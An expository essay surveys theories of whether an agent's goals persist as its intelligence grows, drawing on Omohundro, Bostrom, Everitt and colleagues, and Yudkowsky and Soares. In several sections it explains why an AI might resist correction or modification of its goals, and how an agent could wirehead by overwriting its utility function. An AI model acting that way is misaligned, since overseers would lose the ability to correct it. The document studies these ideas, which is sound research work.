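# Do preferences stay stable as intelligence increases?

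## What it means for preferences to change with intelligence

An agent is anything that chooses between options according to what it wants. People are agents, and AI systems that write software or run experiments for their users are agents in a looser sense. Most agents want several things at once, some of which conflict. For example, a student may want both to sleep and to pass tomorrow's exam. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about what happens to these wants when the agent becomes more intelligent.

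As an agent becomes more intelligent, it may act far more on some of its preferences and come to see others as foolish. A preference is amplified if it accounts for a larger share of what the agent does as its capability grows. A preference is discarded if the agent stops acting on it because, on reflection, it no longer endorses it.

Growing up is a familiar example of preferences changing with intelligence. Suppose a seven-year-old wants to win every board game, own the largest sticker collection in her class, and be liked by everyone at school. At thirty-five she no longer cares about stickers, which would have appalled her at seven. Her wish to win has grown, and she now runs a company and gives up her weekends to beat its rivals. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo lists this kind of change, from a childhood desire to win games to a desire for large-scale achievements.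 Her wish to be liked is about as strong as it was. Someone who met her at seven might not have been able to predict which of the three wishes would grow.

Whether preferences change with intelligence matters in practice for AI developers, because they test a system's values at one level of ability and then build a more capable system. If preferences shift with ability, the test results only partly apply to the new system.

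### Preferences, values and reflection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as an agent's comparative evaluation, such as one person's ranking of tea above coffee, whatever the merits of tea. In this sense, what an agent prefers can differ from what it does. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices alone, with no mention of mental states, so that a person who stops choosing tea has by definition changed her preferences. Most economists did not go that far. Investigating whether changed behaviour comes from changed values also requires distinguishing preferences from choices. That distinction is hard to apply to a language model (a program that developers train to produce text), because most of what researchers observe is its output.

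A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants only because it leads to something else it wants. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses orange juice as an example. Someone who enjoys the taste values the juice terminally, but she values opening her car door instrumentally, because she needs to drive to buy some.

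Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, gives each its own function. Utility, U, measures how much the agent likes an outcome. Expected utility, EU, scores an action by the outcomes it is likely to bring, each weighted by its probability P:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

Suppose that a shopper values juice at 10 units, that the bother of the trip takes away 2, and that she thinks it 90% likely that the shop has juice. The expected utility of the trip is 0.9 × (10 − 2) + 0.1 × (−2) = 7. Staying at home has a utility of 0, so she goes. If she learns that the shelf is empty, the trip's expected utility falls to −2 and she stays at home, but she still values juice at 10. In the standard theory, learning changes only the expected utilities. In people, something with purely instrumental value can also acquire some terminal value. *If Anyone Builds It* gives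 the example of someone who has driven the same road to the shop a hundred times, and who may grow fond of the drive and miss it after moving away.

A preference for juice or cigarettes is a first-order preference. A second-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have, such as a smoker's wish that he did not want to smoke. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the person on this idea in 1971, and Pomona College course notes on his paper describe its contrast between two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to want it. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may also have conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which of them wins. If both men had more self-control, the unwilling addict would use it to quit, while the wanton would presumably go on following whichever desire was stronger. So an agent with conflicting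 desires can discard a preference in the sense above only if it also has a view about which desire ought to win.

An agent reflects when it examines its own preferences, which may lead it to keep, change or drop them. For example, a man might notice that he enjoys a colleague's failures, ask himself whether he wants to be someone who does, and decide that he does not.

Contradictions give an agent another reason to reflect. Preferences are coherent to the degree that they fit together without contradiction, so that one ranking can describe them. In the textbook case of incoherence, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with A and pays ten cents to swap it for C, ten more to swap C for B, and ten more to swap B for A. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. A collector clever enough to see the pattern has a reason to change something.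 The argument assumes that she will always pay a little for a stamp she likes better, however much she has already spent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this way of combining stamps and money as controversial. Even if she accepts the argument, it doesn't show which of the three preferences she should give up.

A person may also have no settled preference between two options, and the same entry sorts these gaps by how they can close. Some have exactly one resolution, which more knowledge or thought would uncover. Others could close in several ways, and nothing settles beforehand which it will be. A few may never close. For example, a person may be unable to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Much of the dispute about intelligence and values is about which description fits a conflicted agent. If its conflicts have only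 one resolution, a more intelligent version of the agent will probably find it and an outsider has some hope of predicting it, but if there are several, intelligence alone does not determine which one the agent reaches.

Reflective equilibrium is a state in which further reflection changes an agent's core preferences only slightly or not at all. The term comes from moral philosophy, where John Rawls used it for a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of relevant argument and theory. For example, a woman might believe that lying is always wrong but also judge it right to lie to a violent man about where his wife is hiding. She can give up the judgment or add an exception to the principle. If she adds the exception, and no later argument changes her judgment or the revised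 principle, she has reached equilibrium on that point.

Rawls allowed reflection to overturn a person's initial convictions, so someone can reach reflective equilibrium without keeping them. Philosophers still disagree about whether initial judgments deserve extra weight. If they do, people who begin with different judgments may well end with different ones. Rawls also meant the method to justify moral views, but writers who apply the term to AI leave that purpose out. In their usage, an AI system could be in reflective equilibrium while holding values that no human shares.

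### Three changes that look alike from outside

A woman who bought a carton of orange juice every week stops buying it. Her receipts do not show why.

A person's preference can change because she has learned something. Suppose she drank juice for the vitamin C, then switched to red peppers after reading that they contain more of it. Her belief about the means has changed, but she still wants vitamin C. Similarly, a person who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may well drop that preference if she stops believing it works.

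Or she may have gained more power to get what she always wanted. She has bought a juicer and learned to choose ripe oranges, and she has stopped buying juice because her own tastes better. The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, built a general theory around changes of this sort. In their model, a household wants the things it produces from market goods, time and skill, rather than the goods themselves. Music appreciation, M, depends on the time t that a listener spends and on her accumulated skill S, so that M = M(t, S), and past listening adds to S. As S grows, each hour yields more appreciation, so she consumes more of it, although her utility function hasn't changed. An observer would report a growing taste for music. The model shows that a preference can become amplified with no change in values.

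Or she may have stopped liking juice. The shop has plenty, the price is the same, she owns no juicer and she has read nothing about oranges, but the taste that used to be worth 10 units to her is now worth none. This is the only version in which a terminal value has changed.

One way to tell the three cases apart is to reverse the circumstances behind the change. If the woman who misread the article about peppers learns of her mistake, she buys juice again. Without the juicer, its owner goes back to cartons. Neither step would make the woman who has lost her taste for juice buy it again. The test works badly for intelligence, because nobody can take intelligence away that cleanly.

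Stigler and Becker went further, proposing that economists could explain widespread or persistent behaviour without appealing to changed tastes. They modelled even heroin addiction this way, as a fixed desire for euphoria that becomes more expensive to satisfy as use continues. They conceded that their thesis could not be proved directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites three objections to it: people experience their own tastes changing, behaviour is linked to physiological changes such as hormone levels, and self-restraint is hard to make sense of if nothing in a person's motivation can change. These seem good reasons to accept that terminal values do sometimes change, but the border between terminal and instrumental values is still not sharp. A person who discovers that she hates most brands of juice could equally say that juice was only ever a means to a pleasant taste or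 that she has learned something about her own utility function.

Even after establishing that a terminal value changed, an observer needs a standard to judge whether it changed for the better. One standard is the woman's own second-order preferences. If she had long wished to want less sugar, losing the taste is an improvement by that standard. A standard that applies to her regardless of what she wants is more contentious. David Hume argued that reason alone cannot oppose a passion, and his followers conclude that people can criticize a terminal value as irrational only where it is inconsistent with other terminal values.

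### Four ways to become more capable

Capability scaling means an increase in what a system can do. A person's intelligence grows in one brain over many years, but an AI system can become more capable in at least four ways: a larger model, more training, longer reasoning, or changes it makes to itself. These can affect its preferences in different ways.

Developers can make a more intelligent model by training a larger one or by improving the training. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A larger network trained from scratch gets its own weights, so strictly speaking it is a second system and not a grown version of the first. Saying that preferences changed then means that the later system has different preferences from the earlier one. The earlier system's preferences had no effect on that change, unless it helped to write the training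 data.

A model can also reason for longer, working through more intermediate steps before it answers while its weights stay fixed. This is most similar to a person thinking something over, although the model usually doesn't keep its conclusions after the session ends.

A system that rewrites itself uses its present preferences to choose its future ones. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that such a system would fix whatever it currently counts as a flaw. It adds that AI systems at the time of writing could not do this at will, because they understood their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons. The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts that even people can choose their desires. He imagines a car salesman who makes himself like the useless accessories he has to sell. After the salesman loses his job, the dealer offers him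 a car with all of them. Because he remembers how he came to like them, he does not act on the liking. A system that edited its own weights might not remember doing so, in which case Millgram's obstacle would not apply.

The remaining route is a chain of successors, in which each system helps to build a stronger one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a planned version called iterated amplification, in which people build stronger systems in steps, each meant to keep the values of the step before. Small risks of losing a value can add up along the chain. If each of fifty handovers carried an independent 1% chance of losing a particular value, that value would survive them all only about 60% of the time.

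If preferences stay stable when intelligence increases in one way, that is only weak evidence that they will stay stable when it increases in another, because what determines the new preferences differs. Suppose a model gives the same answer after an hour of reasoning as after a second. Its own arguments evidently do not change its preferences, but a network ten times the size, trained from scratch, gets its preferences from its training and never went through those arguments. If a small model and a large one agree, that may mean only that developers trained both on similar text, and it doesn't show what either would do if it could edit itself. An agent might sincerely want to keep its values while rewriting itself but lack the skill to do so. Even if it succeeded, it might fail to give the same values to a successor with a different design, perhaps without noticing.

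### Where the views divide

There are five views on how an agent's values change as it becomes more intelligent. One is that the agent keeps its present goals and gets better at pursuing them, because changing them would make them less likely to be achieved. This tendency is called goal preservation. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an agent with many conflicting drives to resolve the conflicts in ways that depend on small accidents and that its makers cannot foresee. Ngo argues that values tend to become simpler and broader as an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of more general ones, which he calls value systematization. Others hold that greater intelligence corrects values, so that a wise enough agent would come to care about what is good, whatever it cared about at first. Christiano proposes that builders raise capability in steps and preserve the agent's values at each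 one, in the hope that good values can survive as the agent becomes more capable.

Some of these views are compatible. If Anyone Builds It's *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser* allows that an AI with a single overriding goal would keep it, but expects the targets of an AI with a mix of drives to shift. So it matters whether capable agents actually start with one consistent preference ranking or with conflicting drives. It also matters whether an agent with conflicting drives would resolve them the same way on a second run, and whether reflection favours a few simple values over a long list or mostly leaves the list alone. Ngo's argument requires reflection to favour a few simple values. The belief that intelligence corrects values requires minds of very different origins to agree about what matters, much as they would agree about arithmetic, and then to act on it. Christiano's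 hope depends heavily on whether a builder can check that a stronger system shares its predecessor's values and doesn't just talk about them in the same way.

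## The view that a more intelligent agent keeps its goals

On the first of the five views, an agent protects its present goals from change. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro concluded that almost all self-improving AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this tendency goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

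### The argument for goal preservation

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences and scoring those consequences with its present utility function.
2. Changing its own goals is one of the actions open to it, and it scores that action like any other.
3. After such a change, its future self will work towards the new goals.
4. A future in which the agent no longer works towards its old goals will usually contain less of what those goals value.

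Changing the goals therefore scores worse than keeping them, so the agent rejects the change. It also has a reason to stop anyone else from changing them.

In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference transcript, Omohundro imagines an arsonist suggesting to a book-loving agent that it take up burning books. Suppose the agent could save 1,000 books next year with its present goal but would burn 1,000 with the new one. The agent judges the change by its present utility function, which measures how many books survive, so the change looks terrible to it. Its future self would be delighted by the fires, but that delight has no value under the present function.

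The same reasoning leads the agent to refuse changes that other people would call improvements. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an AI that wants only to build tiny titanium cubes. Learning to value friendship or justice would not produce more cubes, so the AI would not choose to do so.

The argument covers only terminal values. Bostrom points out that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. For example, the book lover might stop buying shelves and start lobbying for libraries.

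On this view, goals become more stable as intelligence increases. An agent needs some foresight to see what a change of goal would lead to, and Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise reasons to keep their goals. A less intelligent agent that loves books, for example, might let an arsonist persuade it to change its goal. Omohundro adds that the agent would first want to find out exactly what its goals are, since its designers may have left them implicit in complicated code, and a small mistake in rewriting them would affect everything it did afterwards. A language model's statement that it would dislike having its values changed is weaker evidence for this view than a refusal based on predicting the consequences, because the model could have learned the sentiment from human writing.

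An agent can have a reason to protect its goals and still have stronger reasons to do something else. Bostrom treats protecting one's goals, which he calls goal-content integrity, as one case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading defences of that thesis do not establish it in the strong form needed to show that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. His argument is about power-seeking, but a similar caution seems right for goal preservation.

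### Intelligence and goals as separate scales

Bostrom pairs goal preservation with the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also stresses that the thesis is about which agents are possible, not how easy it would be to build a superintelligent system with a chosen goal.

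The orthogonality thesis does not by itself imply that an agent keeps its goal. An agent's goal could change from counting sand to writing poetry as it became more intelligent, and the thesis would be true of it at every stage. Goal preservation is the further claim that the agent would keep the goal of counting sand.

Much depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this is irrational, but the man can still plan superbly, so by this definition he is intelligent. Similarly, even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would act on, Bostrom argues that a superb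 planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

Critics reject the definition. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that intelligence could include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing, in which case an agent devoted to counting grains of sand lacks part of it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns already depends on what it needs. The paper therefore calls the scenario in which an AI turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic. Its evidence is about how intelligence arose in living things, while Bostrom's thesis is about what could exist, so both may be right. Still, the evolutionary argument gives some reason to doubt that every combination of intelligence and goals is equally likely in practice.

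### When an agent would choose new goals

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- **Social signalling.** Others may refuse to deal with an agent they can't trust. It could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them inspect the change.
- **Social preferences.** Others may care what the agent's goals are, and the agent may want to please or frustrate them.
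- **Preferences about its own goals.** An agent may have a second-order preference, such as a wish to become compassionate.
- **Storage costs.** If part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, the agent may delete it.

Omohundro's list overlaps with this one. He credits Carl Shulman with a case in which an agent makes itself want revenge even when taking it would leave the agent worse off, and shows this change to its enemies so that they leave it alone. Omohundro's oddest case is an agent whose utility is the amount of time its stored utility function equals zero. Such an agent does best by overwriting that function with zero. He doubts that anyone would want to design one.

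In all of these cases the agent still judges the future by its present goals, and it changes them because it expects the change to serve them. The cases are counterexamples to the premise that working towards different goals will serve the old ones badly. The results can still be drastic. An agent that acquires a real taste for revenge in order to deter an enemy will still have it after the enemy has gone, and will no longer have its old goals as a reason to give it up.

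Bostrom gives the example of a person who decides to have a child. She may not much like children, but she predicts that she will come to love this one for its own sake. He suggests that she may already want to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or that she wants the experience of being a parent and the new love comes with it. In either case, she accepts the new value because of one she already has.

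### Fixed values with changing behaviour

Goal preservation does not mean that an agent goes on behaving in the same way. The following illustration is the author's own and does not come from the literature. An AI system divides its effort between helping people, h, and doing research, r. Its total effort B grows as it becomes more capable, so h + r = B. Its utility function never changes:

U = 0.6 ln(1 + h) + 0.4r

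Because of the logarithm, each extra unit of help adds less than the one before. Help adds value at a rate of 0.6/(1 + h) per unit, while research always adds 0.4 per unit. The agent helps until the two rates are equal, which happens when 1 + h = 1.5, so h = 0.5. Once B is above 0.5, all further effort goes to research.

| Total effort B | Helping h | Research r | Share spent on helping |
|---|---|---|---|
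| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 99.5 | 0.5% |

A developer who tested the system at B = 0.5 would see no research, and at B = 100 might think it had lost interest in people. The agent's preference for research is amplified here, but it has not discarded its preference for helping. It helps exactly as much as before and would return to an even split between helping and research if its capacity fell back to 1. Stigler and Becker's music listener is a similar case.

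The agent would also refuse to delete its concern for helping. If it did, its future self would spend everything on research, which is worth 0.4B under its present function. Keeping the concern gives 0.6 ln(1.5) + 0.4(B − 0.5), or about 0.4B + 0.043. The gain is only about 0.043, however large B becomes. If storing the concern used more than about 0.11 units of effort, Bostrom's storage exception would apply and the agent would delete it.

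Which preference grows depends on how quickly each one runs into diminishing returns, not on the weights of 0.6 for helping and 0.4 for research. If research had the same logarithmic form as helping, with U = 0.6 ln(1 + h) + 0.4 ln(1 + r), the share spent on helping would fall only from 80% at B = 1 to about 60% at B = 100. A developer who knew what the system valued most, but not the shape of its utility function, could not predict which of the two outcomes would occur.

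### What mathematics shows about self-modification

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised Omohundro's argument and looked for conditions under which it fails. In one of their models, the agent does something in the world at each step and also picks the utility function it will use at the next step. They deliberately exaggerated what a real system could do by letting the agent make any change to itself at any time.

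Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and is rewarded based on whether its moves are legal and who wins. It finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Whether it types the command depends on how its designers programmed it to value the future.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment with whatever utility function it will have at that moment. It types the command, because afterwards everything will score 1. An "ignorant" agent uses its present function but overlooks the fact that changing itself will change its later choices. It has no preference between typing the command and leaving it alone, so it may wreck itself by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its present function and correctly predicts what its altered self would do. In simplified form, it scores an action as

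value = E[u(next outcome) + γ × later value, given the agent it will become]

where u is its present utility function throughout, E is the average over what it expects to happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The realistic agent sees that its altered self would no longer care about winning, and it goes on playing chess.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that begins by acting optimally will only change itself in ways that are equally good by its original utility function. The proof is by contradiction. If the agent switched to a way of acting that did worse by that function in some situation it might meet, keeping its old way of acting would have scored higher, so the switch would not have been optimal. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent may still rewrite its code to run faster, because that does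 not make its choices worse.

The realistic agent judges everything by its original function, so the result is not very surprising. Comparing the three agents is more informative, because it shows that intelligence alone does not make an agent keep its goals. A hedonistic agent that planned perfectly would drop its goal as soon as it found the bug. Everitt and colleagues warn that designs based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to obtain reward, can create this incentive.

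A realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned what people value, it will want to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) reports a related finding by Wang and colleagues that changes which improve a system's performance can damage its ability to learn from later feedback. The theorem leaves open whether the chess player would tamper with the chess program to make it report false wins.

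### Trusting a successor

The agents in this model know exactly what each change to themselves would do. A real agent would have to work that out, and if it requires proof, it runs into a problem in mathematical logic.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It is considering building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms but finds proofs much faster. The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it wants the successor to find actions the agent would never have found. So it needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe.

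Löb's theorem rules this out. A consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove S, then S is true" only when it already proves S. An agent that could prove this guarantee for every S could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in their work on tiling agents, which approve successors like themselves. An agent can safely approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would need a still weaker one, so each successor in the chain could prove less than the one before.

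Later work tries to get around the obstacle. *Working through a small tiling result* uses a toy world in which a good agent takes a chocolate and approves only good successors. It tentatively attributes the failure to requiring a proof of fixed length to guarantee all future proofs of any length, and proposes proving something about each successor as it arises. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* builds on a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport about an idealised agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs and never strictly prefers to modify itself. If the agent can misjudge its future choices by some amount, it may prefer a modification by no more than that amount, and the error does not compound.

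*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues for a more general limit, that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. This doesn't rule out verifying a particular change to a particular system. Together, these results show that an agent that sincerely wants to keep its values may have to choose between refusing to improve and accepting less than proof that they will survive. They don't show that values will drift.

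### Agents that make small mistakes

An agent that accepts evidence weaker than proof will sometimes be wrong. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines how much damage small errors can do in Everitt's model. The agent can make slightly bad choices, so at the start its plan can be worse than the best one by up to a small amount ε.

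The discount factor γ makes this dangerous. A loss of size δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent makes its first choice. A change that looks almost harmless now can therefore be very costly later. The largest possible loss, measured at step t, is

ε / γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

where the maximum is all the utility that any agent could obtain from then on. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that maximum is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step and about 1.7 at step 50, and by step 67 the agent could have lost everything. With γ = 0.99 it takes about 920 steps.

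Losses from other imperfections stay within a fixed limit. Suppose instead that the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. With γ = 0.9, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. Tětek and colleagues found that the losses from mistaken beliefs about the world and excessive impatience are also limited. An agent with any of these flaws never accepts a change that looks worse to it, so self-modification does not add to the error.

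These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent would do so badly. Their model assumes that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that no human operator can correct it. The growing loss also matters only to someone who cares about later steps for their own sake, because the agent never gives up more than ε when the loss is discounted from the start.

It is also unclear whether such an agent has changed its values or only become worse at pursuing them. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in the ordinary case without self-modification, any way of acting is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns the highest utility to acting in exactly that way. An observer who saw only the agent's later behaviour could therefore describe it as pursuing a new goal well or the old one badly.

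### Agents whose preferences conflict

The argument for goal preservation assumes that the agent has one utility function that it uses to judge proposed changes. An agent that wants several things can still meet this assumption. Omohundro's example is a machine that wants to play both chess and checkers and weighs one against the other in a single function. The system that divides its effort between helping and research does the same. Both would protect their goals as the argument describes.

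The main objection is about agents that have no such function, such as the stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose a surgeon offers to reverse her preference for A over B. There is no clear answer to whether this would make things better or worse by her present goals, because those goals don't put the three stamps in order. Frankfurt's unwilling addict presents a similar difficulty, because his craving counts against an operation that would remove it, while his wish to be free of it counts in favour.

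Bostrom concedes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those goals are, and that some may want to change their goals to make them less inconsistent. The argument does not determine which changes such agents would refuse.

Omohundro replies that the conflict will not last, because circular preferences waste an agent's resources and rivals can exploit them. Markets and natural selection remove only weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting. A self-improving AI could look for all its possible weaknesses and would have a reason to remove them. Eventually it would behave as if it had a single utility function, and it would then protect that function.

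This seems plausible for contradictions that do the agent a lot of harm, but less so for those that do little. Omohundro himself adds the condition that removing them must not take too many resources. Bostrom similarly says that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping them if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker. If the same is true of preferences, a very intelligent agent might leave some conflicts among them unresolved indefinitely.

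An agent that does revise its preferences also has to stop at some point. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes that designers give the system a further goal that guides its revisions towards stability. The proposal relies on the contraction mapping theorem. Roughly, if a revision process always brings any two sets of goals closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeating it leads to a single set of goals that no longer changes. The agent's goals may still move some distance before they settle. If the first revision moves them by one unit and each later revision moves them half as far as the one before, they could end up almost two units from where they began.

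Even if the agent settles on consistent preferences, its original preferences may not determine which ones. The collector's favourite stamp will be A, B or C, depending on which of her three preferences she reverses. Once she has a consistent ranking, she has a reason to protect it, but she would have had the same reason to protect either of the other two.

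## The view that reflection settles conflicts unpredictably

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI system to face choices like the stamp collector's many times, with results that its makers cannot foresee. They also expect it to lose any kindness its makers managed to give it. The second claim needs more support than the first, since an unpredictable outcome might still be kind.

### From training to settled values

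Training strengthens any drive that leads a system to behave in ways its developers reward, including drives they didn't intend. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares therefore expects a system's goals to be a makeshift collection of things that coincided with reward. For example, a system rewarded for helping people might come to like finishing tasks, receiving thanks and keeping people company. It can do all three while the tasks are easy and the users are cheerful, but they conflict when a lonely user doesn't want the task to end.

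A simple system may act on whichever drive the situation triggers. A more intelligent one can notice the conflict and decide what to do about it, but it has to decide using the preferences it already has, including its preferences about its own preferences. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with humans. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's ancestors' genes, but most people would rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics, and they do not wish they felt otherwise. When they change themselves, they therefore move no closer to what natural selection favoured. Similarly, an AI system could understand perfectly what its developers wanted it to value and have no wish to value it.

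Predicting the result requires knowing more than the system's drives. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two aliens who watch humanity's ancestors a million years ago and try to predict what their descendants will value. The aliens would have to foresee which moral arguments people would invent and which of them would persuade others. Some people have gone from indifference about slavery to opposing it within a single lifetime, and others have changed their principles after reading a story or watching a film. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to revise their values just as messily, but in different ways.

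### Replacing curiosity with calculation

Their most detailed example is curiosity. People enjoy finding things out and value it for its own sake, but curiosity is also useful, because it leads them to information they need. An agent could get the same information by calculating what it is worth. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use the standard term for this, value of information. In its simplest form,

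value of looking = Σ P(answer) × benefit of knowing that answer − cost of looking

Suppose an agent sees an odd patch of soil and thinks there is a 2% chance that treasure worth 100 units is buried beneath it. If digging costs 1 unit, its expected value is 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1, so the agent digs. If the chance is only 0.5%, the expected value is −0.5, so the agent doesn't dig.

A curious person might dig anyway and find something no calculation would have led her to look for. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent could learn from such cases too. If odd things have often turned out to matter for reasons nobody could have foreseen, the agent can set aside some effort for investigating them. It might always check a strange squawking noise in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured soil only when digging takes little effort. It could also adjust faster than human curiosity has. For a long time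 people were content to attribute lightning to Thor's anger, and students today often find the mathematical explanation boring, although it is far more useful.

Whether an agent would give up its curiosity depends on whether it values being curious or only the information it gains. People tend to be fond of their own curiosity, and may even feel some kinship with a curious raccoon. An AI system might have the impulse without the fondness, and would then see its curiosity as a hindrance, much as a chess player would see a sentimental attachment to her pawns. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent system would most likely rely on calculation instead of curiosity, but they do not call this certain. They allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did.

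An observer would find the change hard to see, because the system would still investigate most of the same things after discarding a preference. The observer might notice only that it had stopped working on pointless puzzles.

The curiosity example is itself a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares think that minds with many different starting points could end up making the same calculation, because it works well. If so, an intelligent agent will fairly predictably replace its tools with better ones, but it is still hard to predict which of its drives the agent will regard as tools.

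### A thought at the age of six

Yudkowsky and Soares say they know several people who trace their personal philosophy to one thought they had on a particular day, when they were five, six or seven. These people tend not to think the thought was inevitable. If they hadn't had it that day, it might not have come to them two days later, or it might have had less effect. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that when an AI system has just begun to modify itself, a small change in its thoughts could similarly decide which of its preferences win.

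This is weak evidence about how often people's values depend on such accidents. People who remember a turning point can't know how they would have turned out without it, and people who would have reached the same philosophy by any route have no turning point to remember. Researchers could test this more directly with an AI system, because they can start copies of it from the same state, change one early thought, and compare the values the copies reach.

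Soares gives another human example in *Niceness is unnatural*. Some people read a few philosophy books and commit completely to religion or nihilism. He considers this a naive mistake, but it shows how much a person's stated goals can depend on her answer to an abstract question.

### Goals that endorse themselves

An agent that keeps revising its preferences may eventually reach reflective equilibrium. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would then see nothing wrong with its goals, however strange they seemed to people. Their example is an AI system that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall.

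Suppose the system also keeps making overconfident predictions about biology experiments. It has a reason to correct this, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal, including making cheesecakes. But when it examines its wish for giant cheesecakes, it finds that having the wish leads to more giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants, so it keeps the goal. People do the same with many of their own values. A mother who reflects on her love for her daughter doesn't usually conclude that she should try to get rid of it.

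In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a very intelligent system need not get bored. They imagine one that controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. It might spend its first million years, and one galaxy, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake without repeating any. Once further improvements had become tiny, it would use the remaining galaxies to make the best kind and eat it until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this unbearable, but that would give it no reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares expect real systems to have much more complicated preferences.

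The cheesecake example explains why an agent would keep its goals after it had settled on them, but not why it would settle on strange ones. A kind agent that examined its kindness would find that it made people better off, and would endorse that goal just as readily.

### Why an agent would resolve its conflicts

An agent with conflicting drives might keep them. The best-known argument that it would not is the money pump, the trap that cost the stamp collector thirty cents. An AI system with the same kind of circular preferences among three projects would waste computing time instead of money. If each switch between projects took an hour and the system never stopped switching, it would switch 720 times in a thirty-day month and finish nothing.

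The system could end this waste by ranking the three projects. It could also adopt a rule of never abandoning a project it has begun, which would leave all three of its preferences unchanged. So even if the waste gives it a reason to behave differently, it need not change what it prefers. Under the rule, it would finish whichever project it happened to start first.

An inconsistent agent may not even have a reason to behave differently. By the system's own preferences, each of the three switches was worth the hour it took. Saying that the system wasted three hours by returning to where it started means comparing only the beginning with the end, and it is not obvious why that comparison should count for more than the three the system made along the way.

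A small inconsistency can also spread. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1 without minding either trade, so it implicitly treats $1 and $2 as equally good. If it also values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples. Once enough of its preferences are involved, the agent has no fixed standard by which losing a dollar is bad. It could rate a change to itself as an improvement whether the change made it more coherent or less.

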